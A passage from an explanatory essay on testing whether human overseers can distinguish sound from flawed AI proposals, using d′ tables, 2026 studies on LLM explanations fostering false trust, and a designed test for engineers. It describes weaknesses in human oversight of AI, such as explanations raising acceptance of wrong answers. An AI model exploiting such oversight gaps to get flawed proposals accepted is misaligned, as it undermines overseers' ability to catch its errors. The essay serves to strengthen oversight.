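Now imagine an overseer who judges 100 sound and 100 flawed proposals before any teaching, and a similar set after one of two lessons:

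| | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 60 | 40 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.25 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.51 |
| After lesson A | 80 | 63 | 117 of 200 (58.5%) | 0.84 − 0.33 ≈ 0.51 |
| After lesson B | 80 | 30 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 |

Both lessons raise the number of sound proposals accepted from 60 to 80, so they would score equally on a test made up only of sound proposals. After lesson B, the overseer is much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. After lesson A, they are no better at this and only require less evidence before accepting a proposal. A manager could have achieved the same effect without a lesson by telling them to be less strict, which might even be the right policy if flawed proposals were rare and harmless.

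Accuracy reveals the problem with lesson A here only because half the proposals are flawed. Suppose the overseer's actual work involved 950 sound proposals and 50 flawed ones, and they accepted each kind at the same rates as before. Their accuracy would be 60% without teaching, 78% after lesson A and 80% after lesson B. Lesson A would look successful, even though it would increase the number of flawed proposals accepted from 20 to about 32 of the 50.

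The index is limited by its assumption that impressions of sound and flawed proposals vary by the same amount, and it becomes infinite if an overseer accepts no flawed proposals. Researchers usually avoid infinite values by adjusting the counts slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.

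### What has been shown since

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the AI model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each.

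| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages; Palod and colleagues don't report them. They conclude that only seeing arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but d′ was at least as high for people who saw the full reasoning. The samples are also too small to tell what helped. With about 100 judgements each of right and wrong answers per group, each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could plausibly be luck. It is clearer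 that people accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

People's own sense of whether the full reasoning had helped was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers, too. When they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they judged correctly 67% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong and their general distrust happened to be justified.

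Professionals also struggle to tell good AI advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists and endoscopists. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.4. In further data where the AI's advice came with an explanation, people were not clearly better overall at telling right advice from wrong.

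*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a result close to lesson A. People using different kinds of AI support were about equally accurate overall, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to confirm a suspicion.

AI help can improve judgement, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant were more accurate and caught more defects than those who worked without one. The students had an explicit checklist, which may have helped, and the researchers haven't yet tested the long-term effects. The students were also assessed while using the assistant, so the result can't show whether they had learned anything.

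### A test for overseers

An organisation might want to know whether an AI's lesson teaches engineers to judge plans that use the invented method for scheduling power-grid repairs, which usually works but fails when demand is unusually high. It could recruit 60 engineers and randomly assign 30 to get the lesson. The other 30 would study the same past cases on their own for the same number of hours. Without this comparison group, nobody could separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of time spent on the subject, which was also the problem with the chess grandmasters.

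A month later, each engineer would judge 20 plans they had never seen:

- Ten would be sound. A few of these would involve high demand but handle it in some other way, so that nobody could pass by rejecting every plan that mentions high demand.
- Five would use the method when demand is too high for it. These test whether the engineer knows where the idea fails.
- Five would contain a planted error, such as sending one crew to two places at once.

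The engineers would have to say what was wrong with each plan they rejected, since someone can reject a bad plan for a bad reason. The organisation should also report separate results for scheduling errors, such as double-booked crews, and misuses of the method, because an engineer could catch every scheduling error without understanding the method.

The month's delay is needed because a same-day test would mostly measure performance. A longer delay would be better if overseers will go more than a month without using the method. The engineers should take the test without AI help, even if they'll have it on the job. A second test with AI help could then show how much of the combined result the engineers contribute.

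Before anyone took the test, people who had no part in the lesson would need to establish the right answers from operating records or a trusted simulation. Agreement with the AI that taught the lesson wouldn't be a good enough standard here, although it was for the grandmasters' chess puzzles. The organisation should also write down in advance how it will score the test and what difference between the groups would count as success, along the lines Heck recommends. The main result would be the difference in d′ between the two groups.

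At ten minutes a plan, this would take each engineer 3 hours and 20 minutes. Each group would make 300 decisions about sound plans and 300 about flawed ones, so the standard error of its d′ would be about 0.1, or somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. That's precise enough to tell a lesson like A from one like B.

The test is not precise enough to certify anyone. With only ten plans of each kind, one engineer's d′ has a standard error of about 0.6, so a lucky engineer who had learned nothing could easily look like one who had learned a lot. Cutting the error to about 0.2 would take 100 plans of each kind, or 33 hours of testing. An organisation could mix the test plans into the engineer's ordinary work over a year, provided someone removed them before they reached the grid.

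### When nobody knows the answers

For some AI-discovered knowledge, there are no records or simulations to supply the answers, but an organisation can still find out some things about its overseers.

Checking for contradictions can reveal an overseer's mistakes even when nobody knows which proposals are flawed. Suppose someone prepares 100 pairs of proposals, and in each pair at most one proposal can be sound, perhaps because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the same fact. The overseer sees the two proposals in each pair on different days. If they accept both in 30 of the pairs, they have made at least 30 mistakes. But a lack of contradictions doesn't show that the overseer has understood, because they could be consistently wrong.

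Asking the overseer for predictions is a stronger test of understanding. A ten-year plan usually implies something about the next few weeks, such as how quickly a cost should fall. The overseer can write down what they expect, how confident they are and what result would change their mind. The most useful predictions are those where the overseer and the AI disagree, because if they expect the same result, the outcome can't show which of them understands the plan better. Early results may be weak evidence about the later years.

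A third possibility is to test the overseer on older AI discoveries that people have since checked, using only what was known when each one appeared. This measures general skill at judging unfamiliar ideas. It can't show that the overseer understands the latest discovery, and anyone who has read about the older ones will have an unfair advantage.

Overseers can be asked to write out how a method works, a technique Rozenblit and Keil used. This needs no answer key, and it can show overseers that they understand less than they thought. But a fluent explanation may still be wrong, so the exercise is better for lowering unjustified confidence than for confirming that confidence is justified.

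Finally, an organisation can change how it combines judgements. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately and that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, decides when the first two disagree. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, and in all ten of their datasets it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

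However, the method has a serious drawback for oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct decisions, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people and AI tended to find the same cases difficult. An organisation might keep the separate judgements but investigate the plan when they disagree, rather than asking one more person to decide.
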